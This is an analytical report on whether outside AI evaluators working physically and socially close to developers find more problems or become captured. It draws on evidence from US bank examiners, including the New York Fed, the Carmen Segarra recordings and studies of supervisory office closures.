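# Physical and social proximity between AI evaluators and the developers they assess

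## What closeness between evaluators and developers can gain and cost

Developers are companies that build advanced AI models, and evaluators are outside people or bodies that test those models for danger or check the companies' safety practices. Some evaluators work from another country and send test questions to a model, some keep an office in the developer's city, and in 2026 a few began working at desks inside Anthropic and OpenAI. People who work close to a company tend to learn more about it, but they may also find it harder to publish bad news about people they see every day. Most of the evidence about this tension comes from banks, nuclear plants and drug factories, where it has existed for decades.

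### Who evaluates AI, and on whose terms

Government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research do similar work. Commercial firms are also entering the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice.

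The simplest form of access is an API, through which an outsider sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. An evaluator can use it to learn, for example, whether the model can write working attack code, but learns little about how the company trained the model, what the company lets it do internally, or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. To answer those questions, an evaluator needs internal logs, intermediate versions of the model, documents, conversations with staff, and time.

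Evaluators usually get less than this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, finds that METR, CAISI and the evaluator Apollo Research lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Apollo Research (2026) makes the same complaint for itself and for governments. It has an interest in the answer, but few dispute that developers control access. Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them. The contracts are bespoke and their terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had not been able to test properly whether the final configuration was effective. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds that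 companies have no obligation to listen to their evaluators.

Most access is still voluntary, and a developer can decline to grant it again. Laws and regulatory codes have only begun to change this. A July 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluation. California's September 2026 law creates a way to certify evaluators but does not require any company to hire one.

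### Distance, acquaintance and dependence

Physical proximity depends on where evaluators work and for how long. They may work in another city, in the same city, or at a desk in the firm's offices for a week or a year. Social proximity consists of the careers, friendships, professional circles and funders that evaluators share with the firm's staff. The two often occur together because people who work in the same place get to know each other, but either can exist without the other. For example, an evaluator in London may have trained with half of a developer's safety team in California, while an inspector seconded from another industry may sit among the developer's engineers and know none of them.

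AI evaluators and developers are already socially close, whether or not they work in the same place. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Kalkar and colleagues quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and the employees of AI companies and warn of an ideological "monoculture" in thinking about AI risk.

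Financial dependence differs from proximity because it can affect an evaluator at any distance. An evaluator depends on a developer that supplies its fees, its computing credits or the model access it needs to work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve evaluation projects concerned with African languages, institutions or users. Where a project's African participants designed the tests but others controlled the computing, data, funding or model access, they never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the ratings rest on the researchers' reading of documents, but the study is useful here because hardly anyone in it shared an office with a developer. The paper also discusses Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, in which researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that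 might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody threatens them.

Adan and colleagues define independence as evaluators' ability to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat tests in practice and have the means to keep going over time. The definition doesn't mention location, so moving an evaluator out of the developer's building does not make it independent if its model access still depends on the developer's goodwill.

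### What an evaluator learns by being there

The main intellectual case for closeness rests on soft information. In *Information*, a survey of research on lending and finance, Liberti and Petersen (2018) define hard information as what people can reduce to numbers, store, and send to a stranger who will read it the same way. A company's sales figure is one example. Soft information loses something when anyone writes it down, because its meaning depends on the context and on who collected it. Their example is a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest. The officer could score honesty from one to five, but another officer would not mean the same thing by a three. The collector also often does not know which details will matter until a decision comes up. Someone therefore has to gather soft information in person, and that person is often the best placed to act on it.

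Evaluators who work near developers can pick up soft information as well as hard information such as benchmark scores. An engineer might remark over lunch that a certain alarm goes off so often that everyone ignores it, which a questionnaire written in another city would not have asked about. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use this argument to support embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Evaluators who attend meetings can compare the written procedure with what people do, and staff may mention worries in conversation that they have not raised with management.

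Working on site can also get evaluators answers faster. An evaluator who notices something odd in a dataset can ask the person who built it and request a fuller one, while a remote evaluator might need a new agreement to share sensitive material. Developers can also be more willing to give access on site. Remote testing of sensitive systems often means exposing credentials over the internet, and an intruder who stole them might reach the model itself. On site, the company can supply its own laptops, escort visitors and confine the most sensitive work to a locked room. Charnock and colleagues regard this deeper access as the main benefit of working on site, and think many of the other benefits follow from it.

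It is unclear how much working in the developer's office itself contributes. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely with the same access as a developer's remote employees. If most of the benefit comes from system access, a developer could grant that access remotely, and the evaluator would avoid some of the social drawbacks of proximity. Physical presence would then add only soft information and speed. It may also limit that information, because employees may censor themselves near an evaluator or move awkward discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see.

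Closeness also makes recruitment easier. Most people who can test an advanced model work for developers or in the circles around them, so an evaluator with an office nearby can hire them without asking them to relocate. These hires bring technical knowledge, but also friendships with people at the developer.

### How closeness can bend judgement

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or evaluator comes to serve the interests of the firm it is meant to check. The traditional theory explains capture by material gain. George Stigler, the economist who introduced it in 1971, held that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and his school looked for bribes, political donations and the "revolving door" of jobs between agencies and firms, according to ProMarket's introduction to an interview with the law professor James Kwak. Two of the risks of closeness to AI developers fit this account.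 An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access, and it has more to lose if that access is deep. Individual evaluators may also hope for jobs at the company, at salaries that few nonprofits or governments can match.

US bank regulators repeatedly took the banks' side in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009, and many of them sincerely believed that freer markets served the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) proposes that such beliefs arose partly because regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Kwak calls the result cultural capture, which can happen without bribery or bad faith.

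The supporting evidence comes largely from experiments. Officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", in effect at random, received better offers. Supermarket cashiers adjusted their pace to colleagues who could watch them work, if they often shared shifts. Kwak adds anecdotes from finance. When staff of the new US consumer finance agency visited a large bank, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little" by a meeting with Treasury officials, which left him flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to them than before.

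These findings show that the mechanisms exist among strangers playing for small sums or colleagues at a till, but not that friendship has ever changed a regulator's decision. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes "the identification problem": regulatory decisions have many causes at once, and data on whose children go to school together are hard to find. Stronger evidence has to come from cases where someone moved or replaced the inspectors and the results changed.

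In theory, cultural capture should matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and have many social ties to them, where the industry has high status and a purpose regulators can admire, and where the issues are technical enough that people rely on trust. AI evaluation meets all these conditions fairly well. The movement of staff between evaluators and developers then affects even people who will never switch, because their former colleagues are on the other side.

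An inspector's sense of identity can also make them stricter. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to join because they want to protect the environment and who expect that of each other. Many AI evaluators, like many safety staff at the developers, entered the field because they feared what advanced AI might do. That motive could make evaluators more like environmental inspectors than bank examiners. But a shared fear of catastrophe may keep both evaluators and safety staff alert to one class of danger and inattentive to others, which is the worry behind the word "monoculture". Kwak does not recommend keeping regulators away from industry, because their relationships with it also help useful information flow.

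### Weighing finding against reporting

A small model keeps the two effects of closeness apart. Let *d* be the chance that an evaluator finds a serious flaw if there is one, and *r* the chance that the evaluator, having found it, reports it at full strength. Then:

protection = *d* × *r*

The idea comes from financial auditing. In 1981, Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng call this one of the two most cited definitions in the field.

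The numbers below are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Evaluator | *d* | *r* | *d* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Close | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Close, at the break-even point | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.285 |
| Close, but finding only a little more | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The close evaluator in the second row is much less candid than the distant one but still protects the public better, because it finds twice as much. It loses this advantage if its *r* falls below 0.285 ÷ 0.6, or 0.475. In general, if closeness multiplies *d* by some factor, *r* can shrink by up to the same factor before the distant evaluator does better. In the last row, the close evaluator is as candid as in the second row, but its advantage in finding problems is smaller, and the distant evaluator protects the public slightly better. An argument about whether embedded evaluators become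 less candid is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much more they find.

Of 1,000 serious flaws, the distant evaluator finds 300 and plays down or drops 15 of them, leaving 285 fully reported. The close one finds 600 and plays down or drops 180, leaving 420. A system of close evaluators could therefore protect people better but also produce twelve times as many buried findings, each of which could cause a scandal when it comes out.

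In practice, *d* and *r* are not independent. An evaluator who likes and trusts the staff may look less hard, so social closeness can lower *d* as well as *r*. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, before anyone writes a report. A distant evaluator that fears losing access may have an *r* well below 0.95. Both can also drift the longer an inspector stays.

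The model omits undue severity. An evaluator could score a perfect *r* by reporting every oddity as a grave danger, and one without enough context might do so honestly. In auditing research, *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds little agreement on what audit quality means and proposes a definition centred on accuracy. By that definition, a false alarm is also a failure. The model also omits what happens after a report, or instead of one. A company may disregard a blunt public finding, but fix a flaw the same afternoon if an evaluator down the corridor mentions it privately. Companies may also behave better because they expect someone to look.

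Public trust is missing as well. People outside the company cannot observe *d* or *r*. If an evaluator reports finding no serious flaw, they cannot tell whether the model is sound, the search was shallow, or the report understated what the evaluator found. An evaluator with a desk at the company will have more trouble convincing them than one without, even if its work is better.

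## Examiners stationed inside large US banks

Two US agencies keep standing teams of examiners inside the country's largest banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own the banks, and in 2014 its New York branch, the New York Fed, was responsible for four of the six largest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises the national banks themselves. According to an international peer review that the OCC (2013) commissioned, its large-bank programme had about 620 examiners in 2013, many of whom had desks on the banks' premises. These examiners resemble embedded AI evaluators, except that they stay for years and banks must by law give them the information they request.

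### What the teams see and who reviews their work

According to the OCC (2014), its resident examiners have unrestricted, real-time access to a bank's management information systems and data platforms, and can meet its managers in person at short notice. The New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs had its own floor in the bank. Goldman's executives emailed the team about unusual deals and came to meetings to explain them.

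The New York Fed reorganised its teams in 2011. Until then, generalists known as relationship managers had sat inside the banks and brought in risk specialists from outside when an area such as credit or legal compliance needed a closer look. The reorganisation also moved the risk specialists into the banks, and turned the relationship managers into "business-line specialists", who study how a bank makes its money. The New York Fed (2014) put the size of a team at 12 to 40 people, depending on the firm.

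Examiners do not issue important findings alone. At the New York Fed, a finding passes through the lead supervisor, other officials in New York and the Board of Governors in Washington. William Dudley, then the New York Fed's president, said in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2014) that a committee from across the Federal Reserve System now made the most important decisions, and that only three of its 16 members came from New York. At the OCC, different staff review an examination's findings before the bank receives the final conclusions, according to *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019), a summary by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

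The conclusions then go to the bank in confidence, and the public rarely sees them. The chance *r* that a finding survives at full strength therefore depends on a chain of people, many of whom do not work at the bank, and someone other than the resident examiner may drop it.

### Beim's report on deference

The New York Fed failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former investment banker, to find out why. Beim worked with eight senior New York Fed staff and interviewed dozens of employees. The news organisation ProPublica reports that the team felt free to be blunt because they expected the report to stay secret. But the official commission on the crisis published the 27-page report in 2011, among hundreds of other documents.

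A number of employees believed that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked for problems less aggressively and pursued them less forcefully. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. This is one person's impression, but if capture can begin in three weeks, moving examiners after a few years would be much too late to prevent it.

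According to Bloomberg News' account of the report, examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that a non-confrontational style helped. This makes some sense even though examiners can legally demand any document, because they still depend on bankers' goodwill for soft information, such as the existence of a document they have never heard of. Beim later attributed some of the deference to people's natural wish to stay on good terms with those they see every day.

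But much of what Beim found could also have happened if examiners had worked far from the banks, since they would have had the same bosses and attended the same meetings. Managers insisted on consensus, layers of vetting weakened findings, and examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Staff had noticed many of the risks that led to the crisis, but Beim described lengthy presentations about them after which nobody proposed to do anything.

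The report cannot separate the two explanations because it relies on interviews conducted after a failure and has no comparison group of supervisors who worked away from the banks. Beim mostly recommended changes to hiring and management. He wanted the New York Fed to recruit people who would ask difficult questions, even at the risk of disruption, and to assess employees on their willingness to contradict their managers.

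### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, seemed like the kind of recruit Beim had in mind. She joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as a risk specialist on its Goldman Sachs team. She soon began to worry about what she saw, bought a small recorder, and taped about 46 hours of meetings before her superiors fired her in spring 2012. Two disputes recur in the recordings.

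In January 2012, Goldman told the team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander two days before it closed. For a fee, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them, which let Santander report a stronger capital position in the meantime. Michael Silva, who led the team, thought the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to press Goldman about it. He then told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in", because the counsel was worried that Silva would claim powers the Fed did not have.

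Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. This is the clearest sign in the published recordings that closeness influenced the examiners, since this one wanted to go easier on Goldman so that it would keep sharing information. The general counsel intervened for a different reason, a lawyer's view of the Fed's authority.

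Dudley defended the outcome at a Senate hearing in November 2014. According to the hearing record, *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (Senate Banking Committee, 2015), he said that the legal department had judged the deal lawful and that Spain's central bank had not objected. The New York Fed had also made Goldman correct any suggestion that the Fed had approved the deal.

Segarra lost her job over the other dispute. She spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and concluded that it did not. In April 2012, risk specialists stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short of Fed guidance, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present. In May, a business-line specialist on the Goldman team pointed out a section on conflicts in the bank's code of conduct. Silva and his deputy then spent 40 minutes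 trying to persuade Segarra to say that Goldman had a policy but that it needed dramatic improvement. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her finding. Silva fired her a week later.

Some of this fits the idea that closeness softens judgement, because a colleague on the Goldman team defended the bank while specialists from other banks sided with Segarra. But Segarra also worked inside Goldman, and had even applied for jobs there, and she did not soften her finding. The people who finally rejected it were further away. Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that a committee with members from well beyond the New York Fed had concluded that Goldman did have a policy. The Washington Times (2014) adds that regulators had found detailed policies at rivals such as Barclays and Morgan Stanley. Silva seems to have been more afraid of his own institution's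 lawyers than of Goldman. He told Segarra that he had lost the argument over Santander by insisting that the deal was fraudulent, that nobody had taken him seriously since, and that her position would lose him this case too.

The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account. It said it had dismissed her entirely for poor performance, that she had never been an examiner before, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously and passed them on to their superiors. It also pointed out that she had demanded $7 million to settle. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and the recordings support this in places, although a former examiner who worked with her told ProPublica that all her questions needed to be asked. Dudley objected that the public had heard only about ten minutes of the 46 hours of recordings.

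Segarra sued for retaliation. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, without deciding why she lost her job, and she appealed. The recordings are better evidence than the ruling of how superiors can press an examiner to reword a finding before it enters the file.

### What the examiners missed at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan lost almost $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office in London, where one trader took positions so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. At the 2014 hearing, senators asked why examiners inside the bank had not prevented the loss.

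In 2009, experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of the JPMorgan unit that later made the losing trades, but the New York Fed never carried it out. Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that the recommendation had not come to him for approval, and that the New York Fed's staff at JPMorgan had too much other work, including the new stress tests of banks' capital. He also said that the OCC had accepted primary responsibility for supervising the trades, and that JPMorgan had enough capital to absorb the loss. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the hearing, cited an inspector general's finding that examiners had been concerned about the unit but had never acted.

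This was mainly a failure to follow up, and closeness to JPMorgan's staff doesn't explain it well. Even the New York Fed's largest teams had only about 40 people to cover banks that operated in 65 countries on average. Examiners in JPMorgan's New York offices were also far from the trading floor in London. Beim, who testified at the same hearing, saw bureaucratic infighting in the case. A friendlier view of JPMorgan may have made the examination seem less urgent, but nothing in the testimony shows this.

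Another case from the hearing suggests that examiners can miss misconduct because finding it is not their job, rather than because they are too close to the bank. Senate investigators working outside Credit Suisse had exposed the secret accounts that the bank set up for American clients, and Senator Jeff Merkley asked why the supervisors who were there every day had not found them. Dudley compared the supervisors' work to a fire warden's rather than a police officer's. He said they looked for threats to a bank's safety and soundness and had never spent much effort on tax evasion.

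In the other case, JPMorgan was using an aggressive reading of the law to exceed a cap on its commodities holdings, and the New York Fed's examiners raised concerns. According to Brown, citing a Senate investigation, the Fed's lawyers accepted the bank's reading.

### The advice to move examiners out

Meanwhile, in 2013, the OCC had invited a group of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, countries whose large banks had come through the crisis well, to review its supervision. The group, led by a former International Monetary Fund official, advised the OCC to move most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and keep a much smaller resident presence at the banks.

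Capture played only a small part in their reasoning. They thought a move would make the OCC look more independent, but they were more concerned that examiners inside one bank rarely talked to examiners inside another. Specialists were assigned to single banks when several banks needed them. Examiners who knew only one bank also had nothing to compare it with, and might assume that its controls were adequate. If so, closeness lowers *d*, the chance of finding a flaw. Part of this effect comes from covering a single firm, so moving the examiner out of the bank would not remove it. An examiner who worked in an OCC office but covered the same bank for ten years would have a similar problem, although colleagues on other teams could help to correct it.

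The OCC's reviewers also found a reason for examiners' silence that had little to do with where they worked. US supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a downgrade from 2 to 3 can automatically trigger legal restrictions on the bank. Some examiners hesitated to give a 3 when they thought the restrictions were out of proportion to the problem. Supervisors in the reviewers' own countries could choose a response to suit the case, which the reviewers thought worked better. An AI evaluator might hesitate for the same reason if a "fail" would automatically block a release.

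The review team spent only nine days on site, relied largely on what staff told them, and did not compare the results of resident and non-resident examiners. Studies of banks whose supervisors' offices closed or moved come closer to making that comparison.

In May 2014 the OCC promised to reduce the number of examiners on site over time. It also promised to expand, from 21 people to 100, a central group of experts who compare risks across banks. It did not plan to cut the number of examiners assigned to each bank. When a similar team returned in 2016, most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked at the banks, according to the OCC's follow-up report (2016). The share of large-bank staff in OCC offices had risen considerably, but mainly because the central group had grown.

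The reviewers urged the OCC to "redouble its efforts". They also described how examiners could work outside the bank and keep their access through secure remote connections to its data, video meetings, and a dedicated room there for visits.

### Records of dropped findings

Outsiders can tell who dropped a finding only if someone recorded the decision. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC did not require examiners to document the internal deliberations or the conversations with bankers that led to major decisions, and that it required them to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC also had no policy of checking its data for conflicts of interest when it assigned people to a bank. It assessed its risk of capture using the tone of its press coverage and how much its examiners rotated. GAO's findings concern these safeguards and do not show how often banks had swayed examiners.

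GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three, but it had carried out seven by October 2024. The most useful change concerns "Matters Requiring Attention", the OCC's formal notices that a bank must fix a problem. If an examiner proposes one of these, or a potential violation of law, and it does not reach the final letter to the bank, the examiner must now record why. An auditor could use several years of these records to measure *r* roughly, by checking whether the share of proposed findings that reach the final letter falls as examiners spend longer at one bank. This would miss anything that an examiner decided not to propose. GAO accepted this change and stricter documentation standards in place of its recommendation to keep drafts, although an explanation written afterwards reveals less than the draft.

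Two of GAO's recommendations remained open. GAO wanted the OCC to track informal recommendations, which a bank may ignore and examiners need not follow up. The OCC saw no need, but a softened finding could easily end up as an informal recommendation. GAO also wanted the OCC to check for conflicts of interest whenever it staffs an examination. The OCC objected that this would shift responsibility away from employees. In October 2024 it reported delays to a project that would add the relevant data to its staffing process.

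### Rotation and cooling-off rules

As of 2026, the best public evidence suggests that large US banks still have resident teams of examiners, some of whom can stay only for a limited time. The fullest accounts of the rules date from 2014 for the New York Fed and from 2016 to 2019 for the OCC, so details may have changed since. The New York Fed rotates examiners off a firm after three to five years. Dudley argued that this gives examiners enough time to understand a firm without losing their independence, but he gave no evidence for the figure. The OCC moves its lead examiners at large banks every five years.

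The OCC's lower-ranking examiners had often stayed at one bank for much longer. In 2014 the OCC promised to rotate them every five years as well, in cities with more than one large bank. The policy it adopted covered only staff outside the union's bargaining unit. In 2016 the OCC's reviewers found that the policy mostly offered new assignments within the same bank's team. Such moves do little to reduce examiners' familiarity with the bank.

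A cooling-off period restricts the jobs an examiner may take after leaving. Under the rules that Dudley described to senators in 2014, the New York Fed's senior supervisors and their deputies had to wait one year after leaving before they could accept pay from a firm they had supervised. More junior examiners could go straight to a bank they had examined, but the New York Fed would then check their past work for bias. Anyone who left its supervision department had to wait a year before discussing business with the Fed. Dudley thought "revolving door" was a poor description because supervision staff stayed for more than nine years on average.

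Beim told the same hearing that these rules missed the main problem. Very few regulators join the bank they supervised, but regulators and bankers know each other and form one community, and a capable examiner can expect an offer from some bank. Silva had gone to GE Capital, which he had not supervised. Beim proposed a three-year ban on working for any bank, so that people would have to decide whether they were regulators or bankers. A ban that long would also put off recruits like Segarra, who came from the banks and might want to go back. Studies of regulators' later careers test whether the prospect of a bank job makes them lenient.

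The day before the hearing, it emerged that a New York Fed examiner had left for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential supervisory information from a former colleague. The two no longer worked in the same place, and rotating examiners or requiring a longer wait between jobs would not have ended their acquaintance.

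## Banks whose supervisors' offices closed or moved

Smaller US banks have no resident examiners. Instead, examiners travel from field offices around the country to inspect them. When an agency closes one of these offices, another office further away takes over its banks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) and *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage) used these closures to measure how distance affects supervision. Both found that banks took more risk once their supervisors were further away.

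### Why closures are informative

Simply comparing banks near their supervisors with banks far away would give misleading results. Manela (2018), discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, pointed out that supervisors may watch risky banks more closely, and that a bad local economy can both make banks riskier and reduce supervision. Banks also have some choice of supervisor, and some choose partly based on how accessible the regulator is. A US bank can take a national charter, which puts it under the OCC, or a state charter, which puts it under either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) at the federal level.

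A closure avoids much of this, because the distance changes while the bank stays where it is. But it only helps if the agency closed the office for reasons unrelated to the banks it supervised, which seems to be largely true. In an earlier version of their study, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) showed that when one of the OCC's larger offices lost business, the OCC tended to merge a smaller neighbouring office into it, so the small office closed because of a decline in the large office's area. Lim and colleagues similarly found that, across the three federal agencies, changes in the risk, performance and size of an office's banks did not predict its closure.

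The researchers then compared the change at affected banks with the change at other banks in the same area over the same period. A local recession should hit both groups, so it should not distort the difference between them.

The estimates combine the effect of distance with the other effects of a closure. The bank also gets new examiners, who do not know it and may already have too many banks to cover. Experienced staff may resign when their office closes. But the new examiners have not had time to befriend the bank's managers, so if the old examiners had grown lenient, a closure could make supervision tougher despite the distance.

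### Higher dividends and less capital

The OCC had more than 60 field offices. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela traced their openings and closings from 1984 to 2014 through the agency's archived telephone directories, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*

After a closure, the affected banks held less Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or their insurer lose anything. In the 2017 version of the study, the ratio of this capital to total assets fell by 2.3% relative to other banks. The fall was 3.7% in a stricter comparison, which compared affected banks with others in the same metropolitan area and also allowed for changes at each supervisory office. These are percentages of the ratio itself, so a 3.7% fall would take a bank with capital worth 8% of its assets down to about 7.7%.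 The two groups' ratios had moved in parallel before the closures. The gap opened about a year afterwards and lasted for more than four years.

Banks did this by paying out cash, raising their dividends by 10% more than similar banks did. Their loan losses did not detectably change. In the 2021 version, they also lent more than similar banks.

Two to three years after an office closed, the quarterly failure rate of affected banks was an estimated 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points higher, or between one and two extra failures a year for every 1,000 banks. This result is less certain than the one for capital, and it is only weakly significant in the stricter comparison.

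Capital fell after closures even though OCC headquarters could still read every bank's capital ratio in its regular reports. The ratio does not fully show how risky a bank's assets are. Local examiners who know the loans can require a bank to hold more than the legal minimum, and Gopalan and colleagues found that the effect of closures operated through the ratings examiners give. After a closure, the OCC probably had less basis for demanding more capital. An AI evaluator who receives a developer's test results but cannot see how its staff produced them is in a similar position.

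Two further checks support the result. Banks increased their capital by a similar amount when an office opened nearby, and closures had no effect on state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise. The effect was also consistent over the three decades, although information technology improved greatly. This is some evidence that an examiner's location still matters when remote access improves, at least with the technology of the time.

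The evidence that distance itself caused the change is weaker. The researchers concluded that capital fell further where a closure had added more to the drive between the bank and its supervisors, and in the 2021 version they name proximity as a channel for the effects. But in the 2017 results, the relationship was not statistically significant across all banks. It was significant in both the basic and the stricter comparison for only one size class, which supplied about 7% of the observations. Some of the effect may therefore come from the disruption of changing offices.

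Banks that had a longer relationship with the closed office reacted less to losing it, which complicates the case for closeness. If examiners' knowledge of a bank grew more valuable every year, these banks should have reacted more. Perhaps examiners had become more lenient towards banks they had known for a long time, and so had less influence to lose. But these banks may also have been more cautious to begin with.

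### A test for capture

Lim and colleagues studied 11 office closures between 2004 and 2011, of which five were by the OCC, five by the FDIC and one by the Federal Reserve. They limited the sample to community banks, which lend locally and whose examiners travel to them, and compared banks in the same county that had different supervising offices. They could not observe which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the agency's nearest one. This probably put some banks in the wrong group.

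The paper tests for capture by checking how banks' risk changes when nearby examiners move away. Banks should become riskier if those examiners supervised better because they knew more, but safer if those examiners were captured, because the new examiners are further from the banks' influence.

Banks became riskier after their supervisors' offices closed or moved. They increased their lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier categories such as commercial property. A standard measure of how far a bank is from insolvency worsened by 19–32% of its average value. There was no clear sign that the banks also held more capital, which might have made the riskier lending harmless or even good for local borrowers. Banks that had lost their supervisors' office before the 2008–09 financial crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail. Larger increases in distance led to riskier behaviour,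 which supports the driving-time result from the OCC study.

Lim and colleagues also studied what the nearby examiners had been doing. Banks are supposed to set money aside for loans they expect to go bad. After a closure, banks set aside less and did so later, which made their accounts look healthier than they were. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that nearby examiners are better at finding problems, because someone has to judge the quality of the loans to know that the reserve is too small. Dividends rose in this study too. Banks' returns fell relative to the risks they took, possibly because they had lost a source of advice.

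The test shows only which effect of closeness is stronger on average. Capture may well have existed in some of these offices, or softened some findings in all of them. The closures are evidence about the product of *d*, the chance that an examiner finds a flaw, and *r*, the chance that the examiner reports it at full strength, but not about either factor separately. If closeness did reduce *r*, the gain in *d* more than made up for the loss. The two studies also overlap, since both include OCC closures from the 2000s, so they should not count as fully separate confirmations.

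### When the examiners resigned

In the 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. The bank for the ninth district had been in Little Rock, Arkansas, since the system began. Texas had sought the bank as early as the 1950s, and it moved to Dallas in 1983, after Arkansas's congressional delegation had weakened. Kandrac and Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because politics, rather than the condition of the thrifts, caused it.

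According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left rather than move, and most of the other 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because the supervisor took longer to close insolvent ones. A regional slump is unlikely to explain these patterns, because Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) found none of them at similar institutions in the area that had a different supervisor. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found that the additional risk-taking stopped about two years after the move, when an emergency effort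 brought in examiners from other parts of the country.

Researchers often cite this case alongside the office closures, but it is weak evidence about the effects of distance. Dallas was closer than Little Rock to the district's many Texas thrifts, and those thrifts still took more risk. The district had lost its examiners, and things improved when it got new ones, most of whom were new to the area.

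Other work also finds that examiners' time matters. The Federal Reserve's supervisors spend more hours on the largest firms in each of its districts, even those that would not rank among the largest in another district. In an abstract for the American Finance Association's *Financial Regulation* (2018) session, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser report that these firms were less volatile and held loans that were less risky than those of matched firms in other districts, but did not earn less or grow more slowly.

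Moving a team of AI evaluators, whether closer to a developer or farther away, could therefore do harm if many of them resign. A government that moved its evaluators out of a developer's city to protect their independence might lose far more through resignations than it gained.

### Local loyalties and political connections

Some studies find that local supervisors are more lenient. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied state banks that federal and state regulators took turns examining, so they could compare the two regulators on the same bank. According to Rezende and Wu's summary of the results, federal regulators were less lenient, and banks reported higher capital ratios after a federal examination than after a state one. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy.

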